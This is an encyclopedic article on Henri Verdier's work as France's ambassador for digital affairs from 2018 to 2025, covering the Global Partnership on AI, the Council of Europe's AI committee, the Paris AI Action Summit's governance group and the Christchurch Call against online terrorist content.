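# Henri Verdier as French ambassador for digital affairs and his AI diplomacy, 2018 to 2025

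## The post of ambassador for digital affairs and how Verdier carried it out

Henri Verdier, a French entrepreneur and former senior official, was France's ambassador for digital affairs from December 2018 to 2025. The ambassador works from the foreign ministry in Paris and speaks for France in international talks on cybersecurity, internet governance, online content and artificial intelligence. During Verdier's term, this included the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada started, the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online, and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He had a handful of staff and no authority over anyone outside his office, so how much of France's record in these years was his doing depends a good deal on how the post works.

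### An ambassador without an embassy

Verdier was a thematic ambassador, the French government's term for an ambassador assigned to a subject, such as global health, migration or sport. Ordinary ambassadors, whose role is defined by a 1979 decree, represent France in one country or at one international organisation. The use of thematic ambassadors grew rapidly after August 1998, when President Jacques Chirac asked for ambassadors on the environment, on human rights, and on drugs and organised crime. There were 27 in 2011 and 20 at the start of 2020, according to *Rapport d'information sur les ambassadeurs thématiques* (Delahaye and Féraud, 2020), a report by two senators for the finance committee.

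A head of department could do much of the same work, but the title of ambassador mainly helps its holder get meetings. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, told the Senate that without it his ambassador for migration could not have met some of the people he needed to see, including heads of state and government. The ministry also told the senators that the rank helps an envoy in Paris when he or she has to bring several ministries together.

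The post carries no legal authority. Delahaye and Féraud found no text that defines what a thematic ambassador may do, so the role depends on the mission letter each ambassador receives from the minister, and five of the twenty in post had none. Verdier's letter required him to report on his activities. These reports are the fullest record of his work, though his own office wrote them.

The digital post grew out of internet governance, the international negotiations over how the internet is run and who has a say in it. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces the post to 2005, the year of the second UN summit on the information society, when France made Bertrand de La Chapelle its adviser for international negotiations on the internet. He became a thematic ambassador a year later. Richard Boidin followed in 2011 and David Martinon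 in 2013, both as "special representative". Martinon's brief expanded to include cybersecurity in 2015. In November 2017 he received the title of ambassador for digital affairs, and his brief grew to cover terrorist content and manipulated information.

Three weeks after that decree, on 15 December 2017, Le Drian presented an international digital strategy for France with three strands: governance, the economy and security. Under it, French diplomats were to promote an open and trustworthy digital world, argue for a European internet that balances civil liberties, growth and security, and strengthen the influence and safety of French firms. This gave the French ambassador a wider brief than that of the "tech ambassador" Denmark had sent to Silicon Valley a few months earlier, chiefly to talk to the large companies.

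### From open data to diplomacy

Verdier had never been a diplomat, unlike Martinon, a career official who had been spokesman for President Sarkozy and consul general in Los Angeles. Verdier had studied biology, philosophy and political sociology, worked on innovation at the Lagardère group and co-founded MFG Labs, a data consultancy. In 2013 he took over Etalab, the government office that opens public data for anyone to use. The Open Government Partnership's biographical page *Henri Verdier* credits him with launching the state's open data portal, data.gouv.fr, at Etalab. He became the state's chief data officer in 2014 and then head of its interministerial digital directorate, now called Dinum.

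Accounts of that last job differ on dates. Renaissance Numérique dates his time at the directorate only from 2018. Verdier spoke of six years when he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026). That figure fits only if he was counting his time at Etalab.

According to the same testimony, the directorate had little power to impose decisions. It had no authority over the ministries' IT departments and no say in whom they hired or what they spent. It ran a network among them, issued common rules on matters such as security and accessibility, and could suspend projects of more than 8 million euros that looked badly designed. Verdier put its budget at 50 million euros, compared with roughly 4 billion a year for the ministries' IT departments.

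Verdier started a programme of "state start-ups" to bring agile development back into the administration, because he believed that an organisation that can no longer make anything itself no longer knows how to buy. He also helped to launch Tchap, a messaging service for civil servants, by backing work to improve existing free software. He told the deputies that Tchap now costs 11 cents per official per year, compared with 20 euros for the best commercial offer in his time. He admitted that the comparison was not quite fair, since it set a ten-year-old quotation against the cost of a mature service, and said the gap at the time was about tenfold.

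This reflected an idea he called the "platform state", which he and Nicolas Colin had developed in their book *L'Âge de la multitude* (2012). The state provides a common base, open to all, and lets others build services on it. In 2026 Verdier gave the example of India's payment system. The Indian state requires every bank to offer the same free software interfaces, and more than six hundred private payment services use them to compete. When Verdier arrived at the Quai d'Orsay, he already favoured open tools and had long experience of coordinating people who did not report to him.

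The government appointed Verdier by a decree of 24 October 2018. He took up the post on 15 December, and the ministry validated his mission letter only on 3 June 2019. President Macron had presented the Paris Call, a voluntary statement on security in cyberspace, on 12 November 2018, a month before Verdier started. In one note, the think tank Renaissance Numérique names Verdier among those who brought about the Call, but elsewhere treats it as Martinon's best-known achievement, which fits the dates better.

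### From the ministries to the negotiating table

According to the *Rapport d'activité 2019* of the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, the ambassador coordinates the development of French positions on international digital questions and defends them before other governments, companies and associations. The work begins in Paris, where the ambassador collects the views of the ministries of justice, the armed forces, the economy, culture and the interior, along with those of the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital directorate, and the two secretariats that coordinate European and defence policy across the government. The ambassador then tries to get them to agree on a single position that France can defend abroad.

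The ambassador cannot impose that line. France has no central body for digital diplomacy, and another ministry negotiates on some subjects. Verdier told deputies in 2020 that the economy ministry spoke for France in the OECD talks on taxing digital companies. On cybersecurity, he worked with the foreign ministry's strategic affairs directorate and took part in the government's mechanism for cyber crises, in which the services concerned share their analysis of an attack and prepare possible responses. Once France has a position, the ambassador seeks allies for it, usually in Europe first, and presents it in the negotiations.

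In 2019 Verdier represented France in UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. France sent the UN a written statement of its position in May. In June Verdier argued for the French approach in Bratislava, at a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which works on confidence-building between states. He then led the French delegations to two UN groups in New York, a working group open to all member states in September and a smaller group of government experts in December. The United States and Russia each backed a different group, and Renaissance Numérique credits Verdier with promoting an initiative to get past the deadlock between the two countries.

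By his office's count, he made 35 missions abroad that year, took part in 36 conferences and visited more than 20 countries. He held formal cybersecurity dialogues with the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Japan and Russia. He headed the French delegation at ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, and attended its meetings in Kobe and Montreal. In April he spent a week in San Francisco with his German, British and European Commission counterparts, meeting Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies. He started with a staff of three, whom Delahaye and Féraud describe as a junior civil servant, a person on a fixed-term contract and a temporary recruit.

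The mandate had five aims:

- promoting and regulating new technologies, AI in particular;
- security and stability in cyberspace;
- human rights, democratic values and the French language online;
- the influence and appeal of French digital firms;
- the governance of the internet.

AI comes first in that list, but it was a small part of the work in 2019. The office's table of AI activities has six entries, including a panel in Dubai, the launch of the Global Partnership on AI and a Council of Europe committee in Strasbourg. The table for cybersecurity dialogues alone has thirteen. Renaissance Numérique, which drew on the office's report for the following year, names only four areas in the mission letter, none devoted to AI. Verdier seems to have begun mainly as an envoy for cybersecurity and online content, with AI becoming a larger part of his work later.

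### A European network and four open tools

Verdier's office thought that European digital diplomacy was too scattered to have much influence, so it launched a network of European digital ambassadors with its counterparts in Paris on 12 November 2019. The network was meant to coordinate European positions on internet governance, fundamental rights and personal data. The office also openly sought to establish France as a leading power on digital matters.

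By 2025, according to the think tank Renaissance Numérique, the ambassadors were meeting formally twice a year and talking informally every two months, while a core of six or seven member states coordinated every week. That is fairly frequent for an arrangement with no treaty or budget, and its lasting more than five years suggests that the members found it useful. It is harder to tell whether it changed the outcome of any negotiation. Renaissance Numérique credits it with harmonising positions and increasing Europe's collective influence, but gives no example.

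The office extended its reach through people who already had other jobs. By the end of 2019 the ministry had named 108 "digital correspondents" in French embassies and missions, often the deputy head of the post or an economic attaché, and had identified nearly fifty officials in Paris with digital skills. Verdier's office helped to run the Paris group.

Verdier's work against disinformation looks most like his earlier career. He set up a small team that wrote software instead of commissioning studies, and published it for anyone to use or improve. The team produced four tools in 2019. The first was a collaborative encyclopedia of methods and organisations in the field. Volunteers used the second to classify political advertisements on Facebook, and the third was for finding Twitter accounts that were probably automated. The fourth was a shared chat where people could spot a disinformation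 campaign, assess it and respond together in real time. In June the team brought companies and European associations to Paris for a two-day "non-conference" on disinformation.

The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères reported that the tools helped its diplomacy by giving the ambassador's team frequent contact with the platforms and privileged access to them, for instance over Facebook's library of political advertisements. This is plausible, since a company has more reason to talk to an office that uses its data. But the report contains no figures on how many people used the tools or how many campaigns the tools detected, so their value against disinformation is unclear.

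### A small office at the edge of the ministry

By June 2025 the team had grown to seven full-time equivalents, including the ambassador, an apprentice and an intern, according to Renaissance Numérique. Denmark, a far smaller country, had twelve people in Copenhagen, another team in Silicon Valley and technical advisers in several embassies.

The think tank also calls the post "very marginal" within the Quai d'Orsay, both in influence and in means. It reports that other directorates often paid little attention to the ambassador, and that some services bypassed him on cybersecurity and the fight against manipulated information. The criticism is serious because he had been busiest in those two fields, which fill most of the pages on security in his 2019 report. The presidency also took charge of the AI Action Summit, where Verdier's main task was to lead a working group on global AI governance.

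However, the same note credits Verdier with giving French digital diplomacy a public face and building coordination from below. Officials across the ministry knew that his public statements committed France, so they gradually began working with him beforehand. The think tank believed this strengthened the post's authority.

Both judgements can be true. Officials may consult the ambassador out of habit and still leave him out when more is at stake, because they are not obliged to include him. Renaissance Numérique recommends that the ambassador systematically attend the relevant interministerial meetings, have a privileged channel to the Élysée and be able to raise an alarm without always going through the foreign ministry. This suggests that Verdier was not assured of any of these.

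Neither half of the verdict is very well supported, though. The note's account of what Verdier did relies largely on his office's report for 2020 and his own testimony to deputies that year. Its claim of bypassing names fields but describes no specific episode.

The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, reviewed the thematic ambassadors in May 2025. Renaissance Numérique cites the court's report as finding that work between ministries took up a large share of the digital ambassador's time. It also quotes the court's recommendation that the foreign ministry bring all the thematic ambassadors together once a year, and smaller groups, for example those for terrorism, criminal threats and digital affairs, two or three times a year. The need for such a modest recommendation suggests that the ministry had been managing the ambassadors loosely.

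Another weakness was that the post depended on one person. In July 2020 the ministry set a normal term of three years for thematic ambassadors, with extensions possible, and Verdier stayed more than twice that long. His long tenure gave him contacts and a knowledge of the issues and their history that few of his counterparts could match. It also meant that much of the post's standing came from him personally and would be lost when he left.

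### The handover

Verdier left the post in 2025 and became director general of the Inria Foundation, which is affiliated with Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. Clara Chappaz, who had been minister for AI and digital affairs until October of that year, succeeded him. According to ActuIA's profile *Clara Chappaz*, a decree of 10 December 2025 made her ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence.

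Renaissance Numérique had advised against that title five months earlier. It feared that adding AI would narrow a post that was valuable for its breadth, since the same people tend to meet in the same forums whether the subject is AI, cybersecurity or domain names. The brief that ActuIA describes has remained broad so far. It covers European digital sovereignty, the protection of minors online, manipulated information and cybersecurity, and the calendar for 2026 includes the AI summit in India, the G7 and the G20.

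Chappaz held the post only briefly. On 24 July 2026 Satellifacts' *Clara Chappaz* (2026) relayed a report in the newspaper *Les Echos* that she was leaving to advise President Macron. By early September FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) listed her on his staff, in charge of France's attractiveness to investors, digital affairs and AI. Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026) reported that the Council of Ministers had appointed Abecassis to replace her on 24 August. This was the second change of ambassador in less than nine months, after Verdier had held the post for nearly seven years. Abecassis, a career diplomat, came from the Paris Peace Forum, where, according to Satellifacts, he had been director of policy initiatives. He kept the longer title.

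## Building international bodies for AI: the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Paris summit

When Verdier became ambassador in December 2018, France and Canada were already trying to create an international body for artificial intelligence. He worked on that project, then on preparations for a Council of Europe treaty, and in 2024 and 2025 on the governance strand of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

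### The Global Partnership on AI

In June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit in Canada, President Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The name recalled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Their governments announced a mandate for the panel that December. By the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, it had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the G7 leaders acknowledged the proposal, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the launch announcement republished by the French chamber of commerce in Singapore.

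The idea therefore came from the two leaders, before Verdier was a diplomat. He presented the project's progress in Paris on 11 July 2019 and followed the negotiations during France's G7 presidency. In its report on his work that year, the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères described him only as "associated" with the partnership. It wrote that he conducted the negotiations for the Christchurch Call, so the weaker word was probably deliberate. Even his office, which had reason to present his work favourably, did not describe him as GPAI's founder.

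GPAI's members founded it on 15 June 2020, after G7 ministers agreed in May to launch it. The French Foreign Ministry's *Rapport d’activité 2020* gives that June date, but the same office's previous report, for 2019, also says GPAI was "officially launched" in October 2019, at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris. Macron announced the partnership's structure there: a centre of expertise in Paris, another in Montreal, and a secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. Experts at the forum discussed what the partnership might work on. The 2019 report seems to have treated Macron's announcement as the launch.

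The fifteen founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed them to supporting AI that respects human rights and their "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's recommendation on AI. A few months earlier, Verdier's office had described the partnership as open to all countries. The founders said they looked forward to working with others, but a body defined by democratic values was unlikely to include China.

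The partnership brought together experts from companies, universities, associations and governments in four working groups. The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, under the research institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The centres helped with administration and research for practical projects, and organised a yearly meeting of all the experts. The OECD secretariat's role was to connect this technical work with the OECD's own work on AI policy. An early task was to study how AI could help countries respond to Covid-19. Montreal hosted the partnership's first summit online in December 2020.

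According to the launch announcement, as reproduced by FCC Singapore, all this was the result of two years of work by "the French digital diplomacy and Canadian partners". Verdier had been ambassador for eighteen months of that time. He can fairly share the credit for turning the project from a mandate into a working body, though the announcement does not single him out.

GPAI did not do as well as its founders had hoped. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, found that it had struggled to establish a suitable organisational structure, a stable budget and a clear mission that it could explain to others. These problems are related, because governments are slow to fund a body whose purpose they cannot easily describe, and experts can't plan long projects without stable funding.

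The Montreal centre's record partly answers this criticism, since the partnership's experts did produce usable work. CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités 2024-2025* (2025), the centre's own account, lists 35 practical tools for governments and organisations, including a roadmap for sharing government data and guidelines on transparency when public bodies use algorithms to make decisions. The number of tools is weak evidence of influence, however, because governments are free to ignore them.

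The members responded mainly by merging GPAI with the OECD's work on AI, and announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) sets out the terms. The merged body kept the GPAI name but adopted the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for its budget and programme of work. All members have equal standing, whether or not they belong to the OECD. This mattered to India, which chaired GPAI at the time and is not an OECD member. The centres in Paris and Montreal continued, along with a newer one in Tokyo, according to the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024).

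Brookings expected the merger to give members more say and the partnership a more dependable budget. The merger also made GPAI look much bigger. The partnership had 29 members in September 2024, according to a joint declaration by Canada and France (Government of Canada, 2024), and 44 by the Paris summit the following February. Most of that growth came from adding the OECD's members to GPAI's rather than from persuading new countries to join.

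### The Council of Europe's committee

Verdier had a more direct role at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which is separate from the European Union. In 2019 the Council set up an ad hoc committee on artificial intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Unlike GPAI, this project could lead to binding law.

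Verdier led the foreign ministry's contribution and took part in the committee's work in Strasbourg in November 2019. In 2020 his office drafted the French position with the ministries of justice and the economy. The committee also heard from companies. According to the Council of Europe's report of CAHAI's third plenary meeting, Casper Klynge, a Microsoft vice-president and formerly Denmark's "tech ambassador" in Silicon Valley, spoke in support of the committee's work.

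CAHAI finished its work in 2021, and a successor committee negotiated the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention binds a state only after that state ratifies it, and it needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Verdier's documented involvement was in the preparatory stage, several years before the final text.

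In 2020 his office also worked at the United Nations, where France and Finland led consultations on the AI recommendation of a UN panel on digital cooperation. They aimed to produce concrete proposals by the end of the year. France was now pursuing rules or principles for AI in the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN at the same time. By 2024 the number of such efforts had become a diplomatic problem, which Verdier took on for the Paris summit.

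### The governance group of the AI Action Summit

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 followed meetings at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the preparations. The work covered five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Verdier was the envoy for global governance.

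The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* set out what France wanted. International governance of AI was piecemeal. Groups of states and companies had started parallel initiatives, such as the G7's Hiroshima process and a 2024 accord among companies on deceptive AI in elections. The resulting frameworks sometimes competed. Small firms suffered most, because they were less able to handle several legal systems. Only seven countries took part in all the major initiatives, and 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven, as the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) noted.

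France wanted to coordinate these initiatives rather than replace them with a single new body, and to bring in the countries, companies and associations that had been left out. This aim was realistic but difficult. In a study for the French think tank Ifri, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) traced the international framework for AI to the political and economic ambitions of many players, whose interests often diverged. If that is right, part of the disorder is intentional, and better coordination will not remove it.

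Verdier chaired the working group with Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's ministry of electronics and information technology. According to the September 2024 declaration, Canada had also agreed to co-chair it, but only France and India signed the closing statement. The group met for seven months and had 52 participants: 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Companies and civil society organisations made up about a third of the participants, a large share for a diplomatic process.

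*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, begins by explaining that governance could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice and open standards, not only regulation. This broad definition probably made it easier for states with very different views of regulation to keep taking part in the talks.

The group then drew up a map of the subjects that governance should address. Five of them were familiar:

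- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

These are the OECD's existing principles, almost word for word. The group's additions are more original. It called for attention to linguistic and cultural diversity, market structure, and democratic access to AI resources. It also asked governments to anticipate AI's social consequences, such as its effects on work.

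The group also held that public infrastructure, open standards and widely shared skills matter as much to good governance as texts or commitments. This closely resembles Verdier's "platform state", though it would also have suited India, given its payment system. The statement does not identify who proposed the idea, but his influence seems more likely here than in any other passage.

Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs, acknowledged that the group's discussions on making standards and policies compatible across countries were inconclusive, as were those on reconciling international law with national or regional preferences. They believed that the range of issues called for a designed system of AI governance, but said the group had not properly debated the question. They suggested that later negotiators could use their method, which was to agree on needs before designing a framework.

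In seven months, the group produced a list of subjects and a procedure for the next stage. That is a reasonable way to start a negotiation among 29 states, but the group proposed no institution, commitments or timetable.

The group produced one other document, a review of the AI initiatives of the main international organisations and of regional and multistakeholder groups. The organisations described their own work, and the rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these descriptions. It went instead to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials implementing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

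The decision was honest, but it weakened the project considerably. The French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists the mapping of subjects, needs and actors as one of the summit's two results on international governance. Outsiders can read the co-chairs' summary of the subjects, but not the inventory of who is doing what, which they would need to find gaps and duplication for themselves.

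The ministry's other result was an informal ministerial meeting of GPAI's 44 members. The AI Action Summit press kit had said beforehand that the members would meet with France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, to agree on an action plan for 2025. The ministry's later account does not mention a plan. It reports progress on enlargement and names seven states that expressed an interest in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda. Expressing interest requires very little of a government, but the seven states' interest suggested that GPAI might grow beyond the OECD's usual circle.

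### The declaration and the dispute over safety

The leaders' declaration, which was separate from the working group's statement, called for inclusive and sustainable AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed it. By May, the foreign ministry's count had risen to 64, including international organisations. China, India, Brazil, Canada and the European Union were among the signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

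The United States reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions of national security. The complaint about governance was about Verdier's own theme. His group had deliberately put off designing a framework, so it could offer the leaders little practical clarity.

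Supporters of the Paris summit point to its attendance of more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The Bletchley meeting had admitted about 100 people from 30 countries. Its declaration had 29 signatories, and Seoul's had 11. Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, written by a member of the Paris summit's steering committee, praised the organisers for consulting widely and for moving beyond safety to open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

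Critics thought safety had been the purpose of the summit series. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accused the summit of boosterism and of abandoning the caution of the earlier meetings. CSIS found that safety had nearly disappeared from the official documents but was still actively discussed at the side events. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign.

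Some of the criticism concerned present harms rather than extreme risks. Transformer's *Leaked* objected that a draft of the declaration barely dealt with these harms either, since on energy and work it only set up observatories. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, welcomed the energy observatory but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

The critics are right about the text. In the version the Prime Minister of Canada published, safety is one item in a list for "global reflection", beside innovation, sustainable development and international law. The supporters are also right about the attendance, which helps explain the text. CSIS notes that the larger number of countries made agreement much harder, and a text that so many governments can accept will usually ask little of them. Even so, the United States, home of most of the leading AI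 companies, did not sign.

Verdier bears only limited responsibility for this. Trust in AI was a separate theme from his, and it was Macron who decided to move the summit from safety towards "action". Renaissance Numérique approved of the Élysée's leading role in large digital conferences since 2017, but judged that it had reduced the ambassador's influence. The division of work at the summit supports that judgement, since a presidential envoy was in charge overall and Verdier was responsible for one of the five themes. But a small office in the foreign ministry could hardly have brought together 29 states and seven technology companies for seven months without a presidential summit at the end.

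### Where these efforts stood in 2026

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could focus on the Global Digital Compact, GPAI and a new international scientific panel. The series continued, however, with India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, after Verdier had left the post. GPAI's ministers met there and noted growing interest among countries in joining, according to GPAI's summary statement (2026). Ministers have reason to praise their own partnership, but GPAI had at least survived despite doubts about its structure and funding. The OECD now counts more than 500 experts in its community (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*).

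Meanwhile, the UN had taken up something close to the original Franco-Canadian idea. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report in summer 2026, eight years after Macron and Trudeau had announced an international panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes that summer's international talks on AI governance, which followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

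In the argument over Paris, Verdier and Singh had wanted more states to take part, and more companies and associations too, as if the two aims went together. But in 2026, including more governments increased the demand for capacity, while most of those outside government were asking for safety. The United States took part in the talks only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

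The working group at Macron's Paris summit in February 2025 took care to say that governance did not have to mean regulation. At the G7 summit in June 2026, however, Macron called for stronger international regulation of AI, as DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reported.

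## Winning voluntary commitments from states and companies: the Christchurch Call and the Paris Peace Forum

Treaties and international organisations take years to set up, and most have no place for companies as members. On online content and cybersecurity, Verdier also worked with a quicker tool, the "call", a short list of voluntary promises. A few governments draft it, bring in companies and associations, and have political leaders launch it at a summit. Others can sign later. No court can enforce a call, so a secretariat has to keep asking the signatories what they have done.

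Verdier's role is best documented for the Christchurch Call of May 2019, which targets terrorist and violent extremist content online. France and New Zealand took it from idea to launch in about two months.

### From the attack to the launch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. The video had 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, according to Newshub's *The Christchurch Call and the rise of tech diplomacy* (2020). The NZ Herald reported 1.5 million attempts to upload copies in the first 24 hours. Facebook's software automatically blocked 1.2 million of them, but not the other 300,000. People had altered the video in several ways to get past automatic filters.

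The idea of a call came from the government of Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Ardern and several ministers on 25 and 26 March. He later wrote that by the second morning they were discussing what a "Christchurch Call" might address. Ardern chose France as a partner. It held the G7 presidency and was hosting two technology meetings in Paris on 15 May, which gave the drafters a deadline.

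According to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, Verdier conducted the negotiations with other governments and internet companies. He spent 11 to 18 April in San Francisco, early in the drafting. He discussed terrorist use of the internet with the largest platforms and with Dropbox, WordPress and the Internet Archive, where people can store or republish what the large networks have removed. None of those last three was among the first signatories.

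Officials from both countries developed the text with executives from Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Amazon at another meeting in California on 1 and 2 May. The New Zealanders reportedly began by describing how the attack had affected them personally. A critical decision was to keep the commitments voluntary, which made them more flexible and let them apply in any jurisdiction. The text reportedly went through six versions in ten days, and officials sent out the last one from airport lounges on their way to Paris.

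The NZ Herald does not name Verdier in its account of the May meeting, and his office's table of work on terrorist content does not list the meeting, so he may not have been there. New Zealand's officials had as much reason as his office to present their own role as central, but the details favour their account. New Zealand contributed the idea and much of the drafting, while France provided the occasion and a negotiator, Verdier, who had already been talking to the companies.

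Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight online services supported the Call at its launch on 15 May. The French Embassy in New Zealand's *Christchurch call* lists the eight as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, which Google owns. The United States supported the principles but did not sign, mainly out of concern for free speech.

### What the signatories promised

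The Christchurch Call lists separate promises for governments, for companies and for both together. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content and to make their societies more resistant to extremism through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality. They also promised to encourage news media to cover attacks without amplifying terrorist material, and agreed to "consider" further action, including regulation and help for small online services. Inquirer's *What is the 'Christchurch Call' against online extremism?* noted that the text did not specifically urge governments to pass new laws.

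The companies' list is more precise. They promised to:

- try to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist content, including by removing it immediately and permanently;
- take immediate measures against the particular risk of livestreaming;
- explain their rules, and let users appeal against removals;
- publish regular, measurable reports on what they detect and remove;
- review algorithms that may steer users towards such content, and make changes where this happens.

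Governments and companies together promised to support research, share technical tools with smaller platforms and develop a rapid joint response to attacks, all while respecting human rights, including freedom of expression. The text sets no deadline, numerical target or penalty, and protects the companies' trade secrets.

The summit itself may have prompted Facebook to tighten its rules for livestreaming, since a company about to appear beside heads of government has good reason to bring something to show. Facebook announced the tighter rules shortly before the meeting, according to WHYY's *World leaders, tech execs pledge to curb online violence*.

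### The secretariat, GIFCT and the crisis protocol

France and New Zealand shared the secretariat. Verdier's office looked for new supporters and helped plan the next steps, including a follow-up at the UN General Assembly that September. According to the Internet Governance Forum's biographical page *Paul Ash*, Ash, a New Zealand official, led the secretariat from its inception. Verdier was therefore a partner in the follow-up but did not lead it.

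Much of the work concerned the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. Its members shared a database of more than 200,000 "hashes", or digital fingerprints. When one company identifies a terrorist video, the others can use its hash to find copies without exchanging the video itself. An edited copy may have a different hash, which helps explain why the Christchurch footage was so hard to stop.

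Verdier attended GIFCT's annual meeting in San Francisco in July 2019 and a meeting on its reform in Seattle in August. His office counted the reform, meant to make GIFCT more independent of its founders, among the Call's first significant results. By the end of 2020 GIFCT had a permanent staff, a new director, Nick Rasmussen, and an advisory committee with representatives of seven states, including France. But the companies kept control of GIFCT, whose board, according to the French Foreign Ministry, still consisted of the four founders.

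The second result was a shared crisis protocol, a procedure for governments and companies to follow when an attack produces terrorist content online. Verdier spoke at a workshop on it in Paris in July 2019 and attended another in Wellington in December. Companies coordinate the removal of material across their platforms through the Content Incident Protocol, GIFCT's part of the system. They activated it during attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona.

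The third was wider support. By the time of the office's 2019 report, 48 states backed the Call, as did the European Commission, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. In July 2020 the count was still 48 states. The companies' signatures mattered more than the states' for removing content, but after a year the secretariat had not increased their number from the eight at the launch.

### How much the Call changed

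The protocol's activation in Halle and Glendale is the best evidence that the Call affected what companies did. But that evidence comes from Verdier's own office and doesn't include figures on how quickly the companies removed the material or how many people saw it.

A harder test came in October 2020, when a terrorist murdered a schoolteacher in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, near Paris. Verdier's office wrote that the companies' reaction confirmed their progress but also exposed weaknesses, which the office did not describe. In the following days, Verdier spoke several times with GIFCT's director and its founding companies about how to correct those weaknesses. Eighteen months earlier, during the Christchurch attack, New Zealand's officials had tried to contact the platforms without a well-developed procedure. Verdier's direct access to the companies was a real gain by comparison, though it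 can't be quantified.

Outside assessments were more reserved. *Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call*, a working paper from Victoria University of Wellington, judged that "eliminating" terrorist content, the Call's stated goal, was impossible without draconian censorship, but that this did not excuse policy makers from acting. NE Global's *Countering online extremism online* (2023) concluded that the Call had fallen short of its aim after almost four years. Ardern answered in GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call* that the goal could look "lofty" but that the group concentrated on "setting expectations" about what should be tolerated online.

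That is a reasonable defence of the Call, but it sets a much lower standard, and expectations are hard to measure. In March 2024, a group of academics was still asking the Call's leaders, in *Future Proofing the Christchurch Call*, to set up a research group to study such basic matters as how attackers behave online before they commit mass violence. Governments and companies had promised in 2019 to support this sort of research.

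Enforcement was weak by design. Ash, describing New Zealand's dealings with the companies, adapted Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick: "It's just that we don't have a big stick." The signatories relied mainly on companies' fear for their reputations, which works best while the public is paying attention.

French diplomats used more than reputational pressure. From April 2020 France took part in an OECD expert group on transparency reports about terrorist content. Verdier's office described this work as an effort to "oblige" companies to produce the reports, which they had already promised in Paris. His office was also following the negotiations on an EU regulation against terrorist content online. In practice, Verdier treated the Call as compatible with binding rules.

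### Free expression and the role of associations

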